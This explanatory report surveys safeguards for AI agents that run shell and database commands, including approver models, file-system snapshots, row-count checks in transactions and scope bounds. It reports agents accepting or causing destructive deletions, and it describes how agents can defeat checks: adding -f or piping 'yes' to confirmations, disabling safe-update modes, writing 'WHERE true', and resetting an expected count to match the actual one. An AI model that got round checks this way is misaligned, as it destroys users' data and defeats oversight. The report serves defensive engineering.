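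When Wu and colleagues removed the altered lines from the report and left only the names and sizes of changed files, the number of tasks with harm rose from 8 to 14. All of the increase came from overwritten files. A deletion is obvious from the file's name alone, but an overwritten file looks like any other edit until someone reads it.

A weaker model in the approver's role gained less from the evidence. Its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. It had been blocking many commands more or less indiscriminately, and it let more through once it had reports that looked routine. An accurate account of a command's effects helps only if the approver can recognise which of them the user would object to.

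### Letting the agent check its own changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the disk and relies on the agent and the user instead of a separate approver. When a command changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in its own store, and when a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks its path as empty. The real files stay untouched until the user reviews the changes and commits them, which the agent cannot do.

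YoloFS also writes every change to a journal and adds a marker after each command. The agent receives a summary of what its last command changed and can return to an earlier marker if something looks wrong. Linux's standard overlay can't easily go back this way because it merges the changes of all commands into one layer. Giving each command its own layer slows down file access, and in Zhong and colleagues' test this approach stopped working at about 50 snapshots.

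In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked on 11 very small projects in which a routine command does hidden damage. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in one project, by decompiling a program and asking the user. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. After one packaging command, for example, it saw that `src/`, the README and the licence were gone, restored the files to their earlier state, and traced the deletion through three levels of scripts.

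In the other three projects, the agent saw the damage and accepted it. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder, then deleted the original. Claude remarked on the deletion but took it for normal deployment behaviour. An installation script replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which Claude considered safe and expected. YoloFS still held these changes for the user, who could have rejected them, but the experiment had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a user would have done so.

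In Wu and colleagues' tests, where a different model served as the agent, YoloFS did much worse than Caper. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. In the other 36 it undid nothing, and 33 ended in harm. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone other than the agent should judge the effects before the changes become part of the agent's working state.

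The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues scored the files before any user had reviewed them. Their version also reproduced only the summaries and undo commands, leaving out the prompts YoloFS can show the user before a command reads a sensitive file. This omission may help explain why their version did worse than no approval on SABER, where some tasks involve leaked passwords.

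The result also can't show whether the timing or the judge made the difference. Caper's approver saw the effects earlier, had not proposed the command, and was a different model from the agent. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

### Effects outside the copy

Restoring a snapshot brings back only the files in it. It doesn't undo an email the command sent, a card it charged or a volume it deleted at a cloud provider. Caper therefore turns off networking during the rehearsal, which protects remote systems but also hides how much the command would have done to them.

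For example, Ana's script deletes the payment cards of 40 closed accounts. It first requests the list of accounts from the service. With networking off, that request fails and the script stops. The report shows one attempted connection, whether the list would have held 40 accounts or 3,000.

Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a stand-in server that records each request and returns a made-up answer. The approver would see that the script tries to delete cards, but the number of deletions would depend on how many accounts were in the made-up answers.

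*NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a shell that takes instructions in ordinary language, offers a more promising idea for loops. The shell would postpone each call to an outside service, continue with any code that does not need the result, and ask the user about all the postponed calls at once. The requests for Ana's account list would still need separate approval, because the rest of the script depends on them. The 40 deletions do not depend on one another, so she could review them in a single question, and she would easily notice if the list had 3,000 instead. The paper only proposes this part of NaSh and reports no tests of it.

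Databases cause a similar problem even on the agent's own machine. A database server is usually running before the agent starts, outside any overlay. If a command in the overlay can reach the server and sends a `DELETE`, the server removes the real rows. Discarding the overlay doesn't restore them, though rolling back a transaction can.

The snapshot does include a single-file database, such as SQLite's, but the report may still show little about it. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, `make migrate` also dropped three tables. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command because the file had evidently lost data. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

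The file shrank because the command had also compacted the database. SQLite normally keeps the space from deleted rows for later use, so without compacting, the report would have listed one changed file of the same size, no matter how many rows the command had deleted.

An overlay can also miss some changes. ShellVis, a prototype by Horowitz and Heer, runs a shell script in an overlay each time the user saves it and shows what every line did. On the Mac, where they built it, the overlay catches changes to files with relative paths such as `build/a.txt`, but changes made through a full path such as `/Users/ana/build/a.txt` reach the real file. A script that deleted `~` or `$HOME` would therefore wipe the real home directory during the trial run. Horowitz and Heer acknowledge this and don't recommend the prototype for general use.

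### Changes between the rehearsal and the real run

A preview or listing shows the files as they are at that moment, but they can change before the real command runs. The time between checking a condition and acting on it is a *check-use gap*. Suppose Ana previews an rsync command that mirrors an external drive and deletes from the copy whatever the drive no longer contains. The preview shows three deletions. If the drive then disconnects and leaves an empty folder in its place, the same command deletes the whole copy.

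Adding or deleting one file can change what a command does. rsync's manual describes a command that copies `src/*.c` to `save/dir`, a folder that does not exist yet. If the pattern matches several files, rsync creates the folder. If it matches only one, rsync saves that file under the name `dir`. If two files matched during a preview and someone deleted one before the real run, the preview would be wrong.

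Some tools let the user carry out exactly what the preview showed. Terraform can save a plan to a file and apply it later, unless its record of the system has changed in the meantime. With `find`, an agent can save the list of files and delete only those, so that a file created after the preview is not deleted.

`try` and Caper don't need a second run, because the changes made in the trial run become the real ones. With `try`, though, the user's other programs keep working on the real files while the changes wait for approval. If the user meanwhile edits a file that the command has also changed, applying the changes replaces the user's version with the command's.

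Unlike an overlay, NaSh would let commands change the real files directly and keep the old versions in case the user wanted them back. Other programs would see the changes immediately, and the user could undo a command days later, as long as the disk had room for the old files. Gyawali and colleagues point out that undoing a command late can cause conflicts. If one command installs a package and a later one installs something that needs it, undoing only the first breaks what the second installed.

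### When the report has 48,000 lines

A complete list of changes is not much use if it is too long to read. Suppose the script that deleted 55,550 files in September had run in an overlay. At 60 characters a path, the list of deletions would be over 3 MB. An 8 KB report has room for about 136 of those paths, or one in 400. If they came from the start of the list, they might all be in the old copy that the agent meant to delete.

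The software can handle large numbers of changes. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, YoloFS committed more than 100,000 files and took only 3.5 seconds longer than an ordinary file system. Reading through that many changes is the bottleneck, so whoever reviews them needs a summary that keeps the right facts.

ShellVis partly addresses this for loops by putting a slider next to the loop that shows how many times it ran. The user can drag the slider to see what happened in any one pass. In its main example, a script sorts photos into folders by year, but the folders do not exist yet, so each photo overwrites the last one from the same year. The user can see this by moving the slider, before any real photos are lost.

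All seven people who tried ShellVis rated the sandbox as helpful, but they used it on short tasks that its developers had designed for it. Several noticed that they could miss something unusual in a pass that was not on display. A user can easily drag a slider through eight photos, but few people would look at each photo in a set of 48,000.

Lamprou and colleagues added a module to `try` that uses a language model to summarise the changes, starting with the most important. This makes a long list readable, but the user has to trust another model's ranking. Caper's counts are less informative about any single file but don't depend on a model's output.

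A count of changes may be enough to catch many bulk mistakes. Lamprou and colleagues report that people who used `try` often dropped the changes when a command had written outside the expected folder, or when the list was longer than they expected. One example was a command that made every file in a directory executable. These are informal observations from colleagues and students, but they describe people noticing the scale of a command because a tool showed it to them.

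The most useful summary for a deletion is probably a count for each top-level folder. For the September script, it would have shown 7,332 files in the old copy and 48,218 in the live project. The total of 55,550 might not have alarmed a developer who expected to replace a large mirror, but the count for the live project should have, because the agent had no reason to delete anything in that folder.

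## Counting the affected rows before keeping the change

Before an agent keeps a change to a table, it can check how many rows the change affects. It can run a counting query with the same filter, read the database's estimate, or make the change inside a transaction and check the reported row count before committing.

Suppose a shop has 2.4 million orders, and an agent has to cancel 312 test orders that developers placed while building a new checkout page. Of these, 200 have the status `new` and 112 the status `paid`. The agent writes:

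`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'`

`WHERE is_test AND status = 'new' OR status = 'paid';`

Without parentheses around the two status conditions, the filter matches the 200 new test orders and all 1,899,800 paid orders in the table, for a total of 1.9 million. Of those, 1,899,688 belong to real customers.

### A count with the same filter

The simplest check replaces the first line and keeps the filter:

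`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders`

`WHERE is_test AND status = 'new' OR status = 'paid';`

This returns 1,900,000 and changes nothing. Anyone who expects about 300 will notice.

The count and the update have to use the same filter. If the agent retypes the condition and includes the parentheses in the count but not in the update, the count returns 312 but the update cancels 1.9 million orders. A script can avoid this by building both statements from a single copy of the condition.

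Joins can cause a different error by inflating the count. According to PostgreSQL's *UPDATE* page, an update that takes values from a second table changes each target row only once, even if it matches several rows in that table. If each of the 312 orders has two shipments, `COUNT(*)` over the join returns 624, while `COUNT(DISTINCT orders.id)` returns 312.

The count also covers only one table at one moment. Counting a very large table can take minutes, which makes a quicker answer tempting.

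### The planner's estimate

A database's query planner decides how to carry out each statement, for example whether to use an index. To do this, it estimates how many rows each step will produce. In PostgreSQL, putting `EXPLAIN` before a statement shows the plan and these estimates without running the statement.

The estimate for the faulty update would be good. PostgreSQL bases its estimates on statistics from a random sample, by default 30,000 rows of a large table. About 79% of the orders are paid, so the estimate would normally be within about 11,000 of the true 1.9 million. The agent must read the right line of the output, however. In an example in PostgreSQL's manual, the top line, for the update itself, shows `rows=0`, and the estimate of 100 rows is on the line below.

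Estimates get worse when conditions are related. When two conditions are joined by `AND`, PostgreSQL normally multiplies the shares of rows they match, as if the conditions were independent. Suppose 240,000 of the orders, or 10%, come from Turkey, and the same 240,000 are priced in lira. A filter with both conditions matches 240,000 rows, but the planner multiplies 10% by 10% and estimates 24,000.

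In *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?*, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2015) measured such errors on five database systems. They loaded real data about films into 21 tables, wrote 113 queries, and compared the systems' estimates with true counts from `SELECT COUNT(*)`. They defined the error as the factor by which an estimate is off, so estimates of 10 and 1,000 for a true count of 100 both have an error of 10.

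For conditions on a single table, the median error on every system was close to a factor of 1, which would be an exact estimate. PostgreSQL was off by more than a factor of 6 in about one case in twenty, and by a factor of 207 in its worst case. One commercial system was off by a factor of 104,000 in its worst case. Estimates for joins were much less accurate. PostgreSQL was off by at least a factor of 10 in 16% of its estimates with one join, 32% with two and 52% with three.

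Newer tests on the same kind of film data gave similar results. *Bespoke-Card* (Wehrstein, Winter and colleagues, 2026) found that PostgreSQL's row estimates were off by a median factor of 190.5 across all the partial results in the benchmark's queries. AI agents then wrote an estimator for this one database, in under an hour and for less than $10, that cut the median to 11.5. That is a large gain for planning queries, but half the estimates were still off by more than a factor of 11. For complete queries, *Hollywood* (2026) reports a median error of 261 and a 95th percentile of about 11,500.

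For a safety check, an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it makes a statement that affects many rows appear to affect few. *Is it Bigger than a Breadbox* (2025) found that PostgreSQL's estimates were too low for more than 80% of queries with two joins and more than 98% of those with four. But in *Still Asking* (2025), a retrospective on their own benchmark, Leis, Gubichev and colleagues mention a newer benchmark on which planners tend to overestimate.

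These benchmarks mostly test joins, so their medians overstate the error for an ordinary update of one table. The statistics can also be out of date. PostgreSQL refreshes them automatically but not immediately, so an agent that has just loaded a million rows may get an estimate based on the table before the load. An agent therefore has good reason to stop if the estimate is 1.9 million rows, but it shouldn't go ahead just because the estimate is 300.

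An agent may use `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` to get actual figures instead of the planner's estimates, but this command runs the statement. With the faulty update, it would cancel 1.9 million orders and report the execution time. PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* page has a prominent warning about this and recommends opening a transaction first and rolling it back afterwards.

The report is also easy to misread. In the manual's example, the top line shows zero actual rows for an update that changed 100. An approver that treated every statement beginning with `EXPLAIN` as read-only would let the update through. The similar-looking `ANALYZE orders` only refreshes the table's statistics.

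### Making the change and then deciding

The third method uses the real statement. The agent or its harness does the following:

1. Write down the expected number of rows, E, before looking at the data.
2. Open a transaction.
3. Run the update.
4. Read the number of rows the database reports, m.
5. If m = E, commit. Otherwise, roll back and report both numbers.

If the expected number E is approximate, step 5 commits the change only if |m − E| ≤ t, where t is a tolerance chosen in advance. In the example, m is 1,900,000 and E is 312, so the database rolls back the change and no other user ever sees the cancelled orders.

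In PostgreSQL, one block of code can do all of this:

```sql
DO $$
DECLARE m bigint;
BEGIN
  UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
  WHERE is_test AND status = 'new' OR status = 'paid';
  GET DIAGNOSTICS m = ROW_COUNT;
  IF m <> 312 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'expected 312 rows, got %', m;
  END IF;
END $$;
```

The exception undoes the update. Keeping everything in one call matters because a transaction belongs to one connection. Suppose the harness opens a new connection for each tool call, and an agent sends `BEGIN` in one call and the update in the next. The update then runs outside the transaction, so the database commits it immediately and a later `ROLLBACK` can't undo it.

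### What the reported number includes

Databases define the number in step 4 differently. Suppose the agent uses the simpler filter `WHERE is_test` on a table with 312 test orders, 40 of them already cancelled. The update matches 312 rows but changes the status of only 272.

| Database | Number reported |
|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 312 |
| MySQL, default setting | 272 |
| MySQL, with the `CLIENT_FOUND_ROWS` option | 312 |

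PostgreSQL counts every row an update matches, even if the new value equals the old one. MySQL counts only the rows whose values changed, unless the program sets an option when it connects to count all matched rows. With MySQL's default, a check for 312 rows would roll back a correct update if some of those rows already had the new value.

The program that connects to the database may set the option without the agent's knowledge. In MySQL's *Bug #44194 ExecuteNonQuery for update commands does not match actual rows updated* (2009), a user complains that a library function returned the number of rows matched when they wanted the number changed. MySQL's console prints both, as in `Rows matched: 3  Changed: 2`.

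PostgreSQL's row count can also be too low, because it omits rows where a trigger that runs before the update cancels the change.

More seriously, the number can leave out changes to other tables, such as rows PostgreSQL removes through cascading deletions. SQLite's ordinary count also excludes changes made by triggers and foreign keys. If the shop has a trigger that creates a refund for each paid order the agent cancels, the correct update also creates 112 refunds, but the reported number is still 312.

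SQLite's *total changes* page describes a second counter that also includes foreign-key actions. An agent can read it before and after a statement and take the difference. In PostgreSQL, the agent can count the rows of related tables before and after the update, inside the same transaction. PostgreSQL defers some checks and triggers until the transaction ends, so that count doesn't include their effects. Running `SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE` before counting makes PostgreSQL run them early.

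### Statements that a rollback does not undo

The method works only for statements that can be rolled back. MySQL's list of statements that commit the open transaction, and so can't be rolled back, includes `DROP TABLE`, `ALTER TABLE` and `TRUNCATE TABLE`.

Suppose the agent opens a transaction, runs the faulty update, and adds a column for the cancellation reason before checking the count. The `ALTER TABLE` commits the 1.9 million cancellations. When the agent compares 1,900,000 with 312 and rolls back, MySQL raises no error, but the orders stay cancelled.

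Counting affected rows doesn't work as a check on `TRUNCATE`. MySQL commits a `TRUNCATE` immediately and returns no meaningful count of deleted rows, usually zero. A program that rolls back only if the count is too high would therefore continue, with the table already empty. PostgreSQL can roll back a `TRUNCATE`, but it doesn't report a row count either.

The tutorial *Queries and performance* advises trying out writes on test data, because functions and sequences (the counters that supply new row numbers) can have effects that a rollback does not undo. A gap in the order numbers is usually harmless, but even an ordinary update can fire a trigger that calls an outside program to email each customer. By the time the update is rolled back, the emails will have gone out to the owners of 1.9 million orders.

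### The cost of a large trial

A trial update locks every row it changes until the transaction ends. While the faulty update waits for a decision, nobody else can change any of those 1.9 million orders, so a warehouse program that tries to mark one as shipped has to wait. After the update, the locks last a few milliseconds if a script compares the numbers, several seconds if the harness returns the count to the model, and until a person responds if the commit needs human approval.

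Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, describes such a wait in one of eight database incidents that Claude Code worked on in a company's live messaging system. The system's code locked a row until commit, but its own next step needed the same row and timed out waiting for it. The agent's first fix didn't work, and the error appeared 12 more times in six minutes. The agent could not query the live database, so a person had to run each query about locks, and by then the lock could be gone. If an agent with the same limited access ran a trial update that blocked other programs, it might not be able to tell that it was the cause.

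Rolling back the trial update still leaves 1.9 million unused row versions to be cleaned up later, because PostgreSQL writes a new version of each row it updates and keeps the old one for a time. PostgreSQL's manual says large updates can bloat tables, cause waits for locks and delay copying changes to other servers, and it suggests smaller batches. Its example updates 5,000 rows at a time until none are left.

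The count is less useful when an update runs in batches, though. The faulty update would run as 380 batches of 5,000 rows, a number that wouldn't look unusual, and each batch would be committed before the next one starts. An agent that works in batches has to compare the total with the number it expects before it runs the first one.

The least disruptive approach combines two of the methods. The agent first runs `SELECT COUNT(*)`, which doesn't lock any rows against updates, and stops if the number is wrong, so in the example the update never runs. If the count is right, the agent runs the update in a transaction and checks the number of affected rows before committing. A correct update briefly locks only 312 rows.

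### Changes between the check and the write

The second comparison is needed because the data can change after the first. If the agent counts the rows in one tool call and updates them in the next, the gap between the count and the update is at least as long as the model takes to write the second call, and much longer if someone has to approve it.

The update's own count has no such gap, since it describes the rows the update changed. But it can hide a substitution. Suppose the agent collects the identifiers of the 312 test orders and later cancels exactly those:

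`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'`

`WHERE id IN (4417, 4418, ...);`

Before the update runs, a colleague turns one of the test orders into a real customer order. The update still reports 312 rows, but one of them should no longer be included. If the agent adds `AND is_test` to the filter, the database skips that order and reports 311 rows, and the agent can tell from the mismatch with 312 that something has changed.

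In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters where such a condition goes. They defined 16 operations that an agent might perform on a company's systems, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone a role. Each has conditions that must hold and runs on PostgreSQL as a change to one row. A second program changed the data while the operation was under way. Some of its changes, such as withdrawing a permission, made the operation unsafe, while others, such as adding an entry in an audit field, were harmless.

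In the main test, the second program struck exactly in the check-use gap. Each safeguard faced 3,520 decisions, of which 1,600 included a harmless change:

| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, of all decisions | Writes blocked after a harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check, then an unconditional write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Block if anything in the system has changed | 0% | 100% |
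| Block if the row has changed | 0% | 80% |
| Conditions inside the write itself | 0% | 0% |
| Lock the row, check it, then write | 0% | 0% |

Running a separate check first did no better than running no check. Both approaches failed in five of the study's eleven scenarios (45.5%), the five in which a change made the operation unsafe. The change came after the check had passed but before the operation ran.

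The figure shows what happens when a change falls in the gap before a write, not how often that happens. In a second test, programs changed the data at random times. With the separate check, at most 0.2% of attempts led to unsafe writes, because the check ran a fraction of a millisecond before the write. Unguarded writes, which relied on what the agent had read 0.3 seconds earlier, were unsafe in 66% of attempts in one of the busiest settings, where 16 programs each made 20 changes a second. Most tables of orders receive far fewer changes than that, but agents often take much longer than 0.3 seconds between reading and writing. An agent that can't put the conditions in the write should therefore repeat the check just before writing.

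Approval from another system can also become outdated before the write. In the test, when a write relied on an earlier permission check by a separate service and didn't repeat that condition, it was unsafe 9.1% of the time because someone had withdrawn the permission in between.

### What escaped the conditions

The zero for conditions inside the write applies only to the conditions that Zheng and colleagues declared. They also tried five dangers outside that list, and all five got past the safeguard in every trial: a file gained a new user just before its deletion, an approval expired, a newer version of some data was already live, another replacement of the same password was in progress, and a shared computing quota ran out.

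Blocking whenever the row had changed caught the three dangers that altered the row, but it missed the new user and the exhausted allowance, which are recorded in other tables.

The researchers then tried to fix the case where a file gains a new user. They added a condition that no other record refers to the file, which stopped the deletion if such a record already existed. But when another transaction was still adding the record, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the database checked the condition against data from before that transaction committed. The problem disappeared only when both programs first locked the file's row. Locking added about a tenth to the typical deletion time, and it works only if every program that adds such records also locks the row first.

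Models rarely write SQL that deals with this. Kalumin and Deshpande collected 60 answers from two recent models, with the rules stated in the prompt. Only one answer used PostgreSQL's general remedy, which is to run transactions in a stricter mode called `SERIALIZABLE` and retry them after conflicts. Some others locked tables as a precaution, and one locked seven of the database's eight tables to insert a single item.

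Each operation in Zheng and colleagues' study changes one row, so the study does not directly test bulk updates or row counts. They also developed the safeguards and the program that judged the results for the same tasks. The lesson about timing also applies to bulk updates, because the database checks each row against the filter when it writes.

### Where the expected number comes from

All of this assumes that someone can supply E. Taking E from `SELECT COUNT(*)` with the same filter doesn't test whether the filter is right, because both numbers come from that filter. In the example, the count and the update both return 1,900,000, so the agent commits. Their agreement shows only that the number of matching rows hasn't changed since the count.

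An agent that sets its expected count E after seeing the actual count m has the same problem. If it sets E to m, then |m − E| is always zero and the check always passes. An agent may do this without any intent to cheat. For example, it may see 1,900,000 and reason that a shop this large must have many test orders.

The number therefore has to come from somewhere else. The user may know it, or the tool that created the test orders may have logged 312 of them. The agent can also count another way, for example by adding up the orders in the developers' own accounts, since a misplaced `OR` in the first filter wouldn't affect that total. A rough figure is often enough. An estimate of "a few hundred" is too imprecise to distinguish 312 from 340, but it is enough to reveal the faulty filter, which matches about 6,000 times as many rows as it should.

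Sometimes nobody knows even roughly. The request may still imply a number for part of the result. The user asked for test orders, so the update should reach no others:

`SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE is_test IS NOT TRUE`

`AND (is_test AND status = 'new' OR status = 'paid');`

This query should return zero, but it returns 1,899,688. The agent can work out the expected value from the wording of the request, without looking at the data. The query also catches a filter that matches the right number of orders but the wrong ones, which a total can miss. Inside a transaction, an agent can get the same information from PostgreSQL's `RETURNING` clause, which lists the rows an update changed and, if requested, their old values.

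It also matters whether the model or the harness, the program around it, keeps the expected number. Zheng and colleagues compared both options for a safeguard that blocks a write if the row has changed. Each row has a version number that rises with every change, and a write goes through only if that number is the expected one. When the harness recorded the version as the model read the row, there were no unsafe writes. When the model had to write the version into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. One small model, Phi-4-mini, wrote a different number from the one it had been shown in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes the wrong number matched the row's new version, and the write went through. The models were small, and the more reliable ones made few such errors, but a harness can easily store the expected number itself.

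Developers also have to decide what message the harness sends the agent after a rollback. In another of Zheng and colleagues' experiments, four small models received a message that the database had blocked their write, in situations where no retry was safe. When the message mentioned only a changed version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data, the models retried 48.2% of the time. With current data, they retried 26.6% of the time. When the message identified the failed condition and the value found, they retried 1.6% of the time.

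By analogy, "expected 312 rows, matched 1,900,000" is a better message than "update failed". But the agent could then get the same update through by changing its expected count to 1,900,000, so the harness should accept a new expected count only from the user or another independent source.

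## Stating a bound and refusing what exceeds it

A check that commits an update only if it changes 312 rows is one kind of *scope bound*, an explicit limit on which objects, or how many, a call may affect. If R is the set of objects that a call would change, a bound can take three forms:

- on identity: R ⊆ A, where A is a list of permitted objects
- on place: R ⊆ P, where P is everything in one location, such as a directory or a database schema (a named group of tables)
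- on number: |R| ≤ k

### Lists, places and numbers

The user usually sets a bound on identity, for example by naming three virtual machines or approving a list that the agent has drawn up. A tool that takes identifiers can compare each one with the list and refuse the call if any is missing. An SQL filter such as `WHERE id IN (...)` has a similar effect, but the agent writes it, and it skips rows outside the list without raising an error. A list also limits how many objects a call can change.

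The person who configures the harness or the database account normally sets a bound on place. The operating system, the database or the cloud provider then enforces it, regardless of how the command is written. These systems often check each object separately, so Steam's script couldn't delete the operating system but still deleted the user's files. A bound on place offers no protection inside the boundary, so Kaya and colleagues' restricted accounts could still change every order.

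A bound on number can come from a tool's developer, an administrator or the user. To enforce it, the harness or the program making the changes has to count. The three bounds catch different mistakes, as some of the earlier cases show:

| Case | Would a list stop it? | Would a place stop it? | Would a number stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update that matches 1.9 million orders instead of 312 | Yes | No, same table | Yes |
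| GPT-5.6 Sol's three substitute machines | Yes | Only if they were outside it | No, three either way |
| PocketOS's production volume | Yes | Yes, if limited to staging | No, one volume |
| 48,218 files deleted through junctions | Only if the check follows links | Only if the check follows links | Yes, with a limit near 7,332 |
| Atlassian's 883 sites | No, the list was wrong | No | No, the team expected many |

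### Refusing the whole call or stopping part-way

Ana's script for deleting payment cards should reach 40 closed accounts, but with a misspelt filter it collects all 3,000. Suppose she sets a limit of 50. If the closed accounts are spread evenly through the list, the result depends on when the script applies the limit:

| What the script does | Cards wrongly deleted | Closed accounts that keep their cards |
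|---|---|---|
| Has no limit | 2,960 | 0 |
| Stops after 50 deletions | About 49 | About 39 |
| Checks the length of the list first | 0 | 40 |

The last version needs two more lines between the loop that collects the accounts and the loop that deletes the cards:

```python
if len(closed) > 50:
    raise SystemExit(f"expected about 40 accounts, found {len(closed)}")
```

Stopping part-way can also make a correct job harder to finish. Suppose a script is meant to raise 2,000 prices by 10%, but a limit stops it after 500. If the agent raises the limit and runs the script again, those 500 prices go up by 21% in total. A database transaction avoids this by undoing the first 500 changes when the limit is hit, but most web services have nothing equivalent.

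MySQL accepts a `LIMIT` clause on updates and deletions, and it stops without any warning:

`UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled' WHERE is_test LIMIT 300;`

With 312 test orders, this cancels 300, reports success and leaves 12. The only hint that some remain is that the reported number equals the limit. With the faulty filter from the previous section, the same clause would cancel at most 300 orders, but nearly all of them would probably belong to real customers.

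The search engine Elasticsearch has a similar limit for deleting documents that match a query. Elastic's *Delete documents* defines `max_docs` as the maximum number of documents to process, which by default is all of them. In the forum thread *What does max_docs do in context of _delete_by_query*, a developer hoped to use it as a hard limit so that nobody could delete all the data by accident. It does prevent that, but if a faulty query matches 10,000 documents and `max_docs` is 500, Elasticsearch deletes 500 of them instead of refusing the request.

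Elastic warns that Elasticsearch does not restore deleted documents if the operation halts early. A caller can set Elasticsearch to continue past version conflicts, which occur when a document changes during the operation. It may then attempt more than `max_docs` deletions, because it continues until that many have succeeded.

The related engine OpenSearch has the same parameter, and its *Interface IDeleteByQueryRequest* describes it as a limit on processed documents. A second parameter, `terminate_after`, applies to each shard (one of the pieces into which OpenSearch divides an index), though it can be mistaken for a cap on the total. With five shards, a value of 100 can let through 500 documents.

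Stopping part-way is still much better than having no limit. The `--max-delete` option in rsync skips all deletions past a set number, reports how many it skipped and exits with an error. If Ana mirrors an external drive with `--max-delete=10` and the drive disconnects, she loses ten files from the copy instead of all of them.

### Settings that require a condition

For beginners, MySQL recommends "safe-updates" mode, which its command-line program turns on with `--safe-updates` or `--i-am-a-dummy`. In this mode, an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` fails unless it has a `LIMIT` or its `WHERE` clause restricts a key column (one with an index). The database refuses the whole statement, so no rows change.

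The rule tests how the statement finds its rows, which is only loosely related to how many it finds. If the status column has no index, MySQL refuses a correct update of Ana's 500 cancelled orders. It can even refuse a change to a single order. If the shop stores order numbers as text and an agent writes `WHERE order_no = 2222` without quotation marks, MySQL has to convert the stored values to numbers, so it can't use the index and returns an error.

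The mode accepts some statements that change the whole table. According to the database company Percona, it blocks `WHERE 1` but accepts `WHERE ID > 0`, which matches every row if the numbering starts at 1. It also accepts a `LIMIT` of ten million.

The mode also sets two numeric limits on reading. MySQL returns at most 1,000 rows from a `SELECT` that has no `LIMIT`, and it gives no error when it leaves rows out, which can mislead an agent. An agent that collects the identifiers of 1,200 finished tasks to delete them would get only 1,000. MySQL also refuses a query over several tables if it estimates that it would have to examine more than a million combinations of rows. This limit would stop the earlier attack that joined 10,000 bookings to themselves.

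When the command-line program connects, it sets all these limits for that connection only, so a Python script that reaches the same database through a library doesn't have them unless someone sets them there too. An agent can also turn the main rule off with `SET sql_safe_updates=0`.

The PostgreSQL extension safeupdate returns an error for any `UPDATE` or `DELETE` without a `WHERE`, even one nested inside a larger query. An administrator can load it for one session, one database or the whole server. According to PGXN's *safeupdate*, the extension's developers first wanted to protect data behind PostgREST, a program that turns web requests into SQL. In PostgREST, a `DELETE` request with no filter in its URL empties the table, and PostgREST's *pg-safeupdate* notes that a user can do this just by changing a request from `GET` to `DELETE`.

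The extension checks only that a condition exists, and its own documentation includes an example that changes every row with `WHERE 1=1`. David Fetter proposed a similar module for PostgreSQL. In the draft that Herrera (2017) reviewed on the developers' mailing list, the error message included the workaround, which was to write "WHERE true" to change all rows.

That is reasonable for a person, because someone who forgot the filter gets a moment to notice, and someone who types `WHERE true` has shown that they mean to match every row. An agent may treat the hint as the way to fix an error and send the statement again.

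### Soteria's rules

*Soteria*, published in November 2026, builds the same requirement into its formal rules, which also accept a condition that is always true. The printed rules have other gaps, because they only search the query for certain words:

| Query | Under the printed rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `delete from orders` | Allowed, since the rule looks for capitals | Deletes every order |
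| `DELETE FROM orders -- WHERE` | Allowed, though `WHERE` is in a comment | Deletes every order |
| `SELECT LAST_UPDATE FROM orders` | Blocked, since it contains `UPDATE` | Only reads |

The software may convert queries to capitals first, which would close the first gap. The rule for shell commands is also a word search. It blocks `rm -rf build`, which may be routine, but allows `rm -r -f ~`, which deletes the home directory.

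One of the 41 rules in this set is a true numeric bound. It requires the number of replicas (running copies of a service) to be between 0 and 500. That prevents runaway expansion but still lets an agent shut the service down by setting the number to zero. Amazon's check on minimum capacity guards against that mistake.

Soteria's evaluation covered 207 tasks with four models, and no run broke a rule. This shows that the enforcement works, but not that the rules are adequate. On the 43 tasks that involved files, terminals and documents, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 18.6% under Soteria. With no enforcement it completed 30.2%, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. None of the tests capped the number of rows or files.

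### Guards in the shell

In bash, `${OUT:?}` expands to the value of `OUT`, but if the variable is unset or empty, the shell prints an error and doesn't run the command. A script also exits. With `rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*`, Steam's start-up script would have stopped before deleting anything. The more general setting `set -u` would not have helped, because it catches only unset variables, and `STEAMROOT` was set but empty.

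The `:?` guard checks only that a variable is set and not empty, not that its value is right. `rm -rf "${HOME:?}"` still deletes the home directory, because `HOME` has a value. The guard also works only if the agent includes it when writing the command.

GNU `rm` refuses by default to delete `/` (the `--preserve-root` option), but `/*` gets past this check. The less familiar `--one-file-system` option skips any folder inside the target that is on a different drive or partition from the target. It would probably have saved the backup drive in the Steam case, since Linux usually attaches external drives inside another folder.

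The `-I` option makes `rm` prompt once before it deletes more than three files or deletes recursively. For `rm -I *.txt` with 200 matching files, the prompt is `remove 200 arguments?`, which gives the number of files affected. For Ana's build directory with 3,400 files, the prompt is `remove 1 argument recursively?`, because `rm` counts the names it receives, not the files inside them.

### Questions that the agent answers itself

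A confirmation question works by making a person stop and reconsider. If the agent answers, the answer comes from the same model that chose the command, usually with no new information. An agent can also avoid the question by adding `-f` after `-I`, piping in the output of `yes` (a program that prints "y" until stopped), or using a flag such as Terraform's `-auto-approve`.

Requiring more typing to confirm an action doesn't help much. Some websites make users type a project's name before they can delete the project, which is tedious enough to make a person think, but an agent copies the name from the page.

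Many harnesses run commands with no keyboard attached, so nothing can answer the confirmation prompt from `rm -I`. The command treats the missing answer as a no, deletes nothing and exits with a success code. An agent that checks only the exit code will report a deletion that never happened, and one that checks the files may try again with `-f`.

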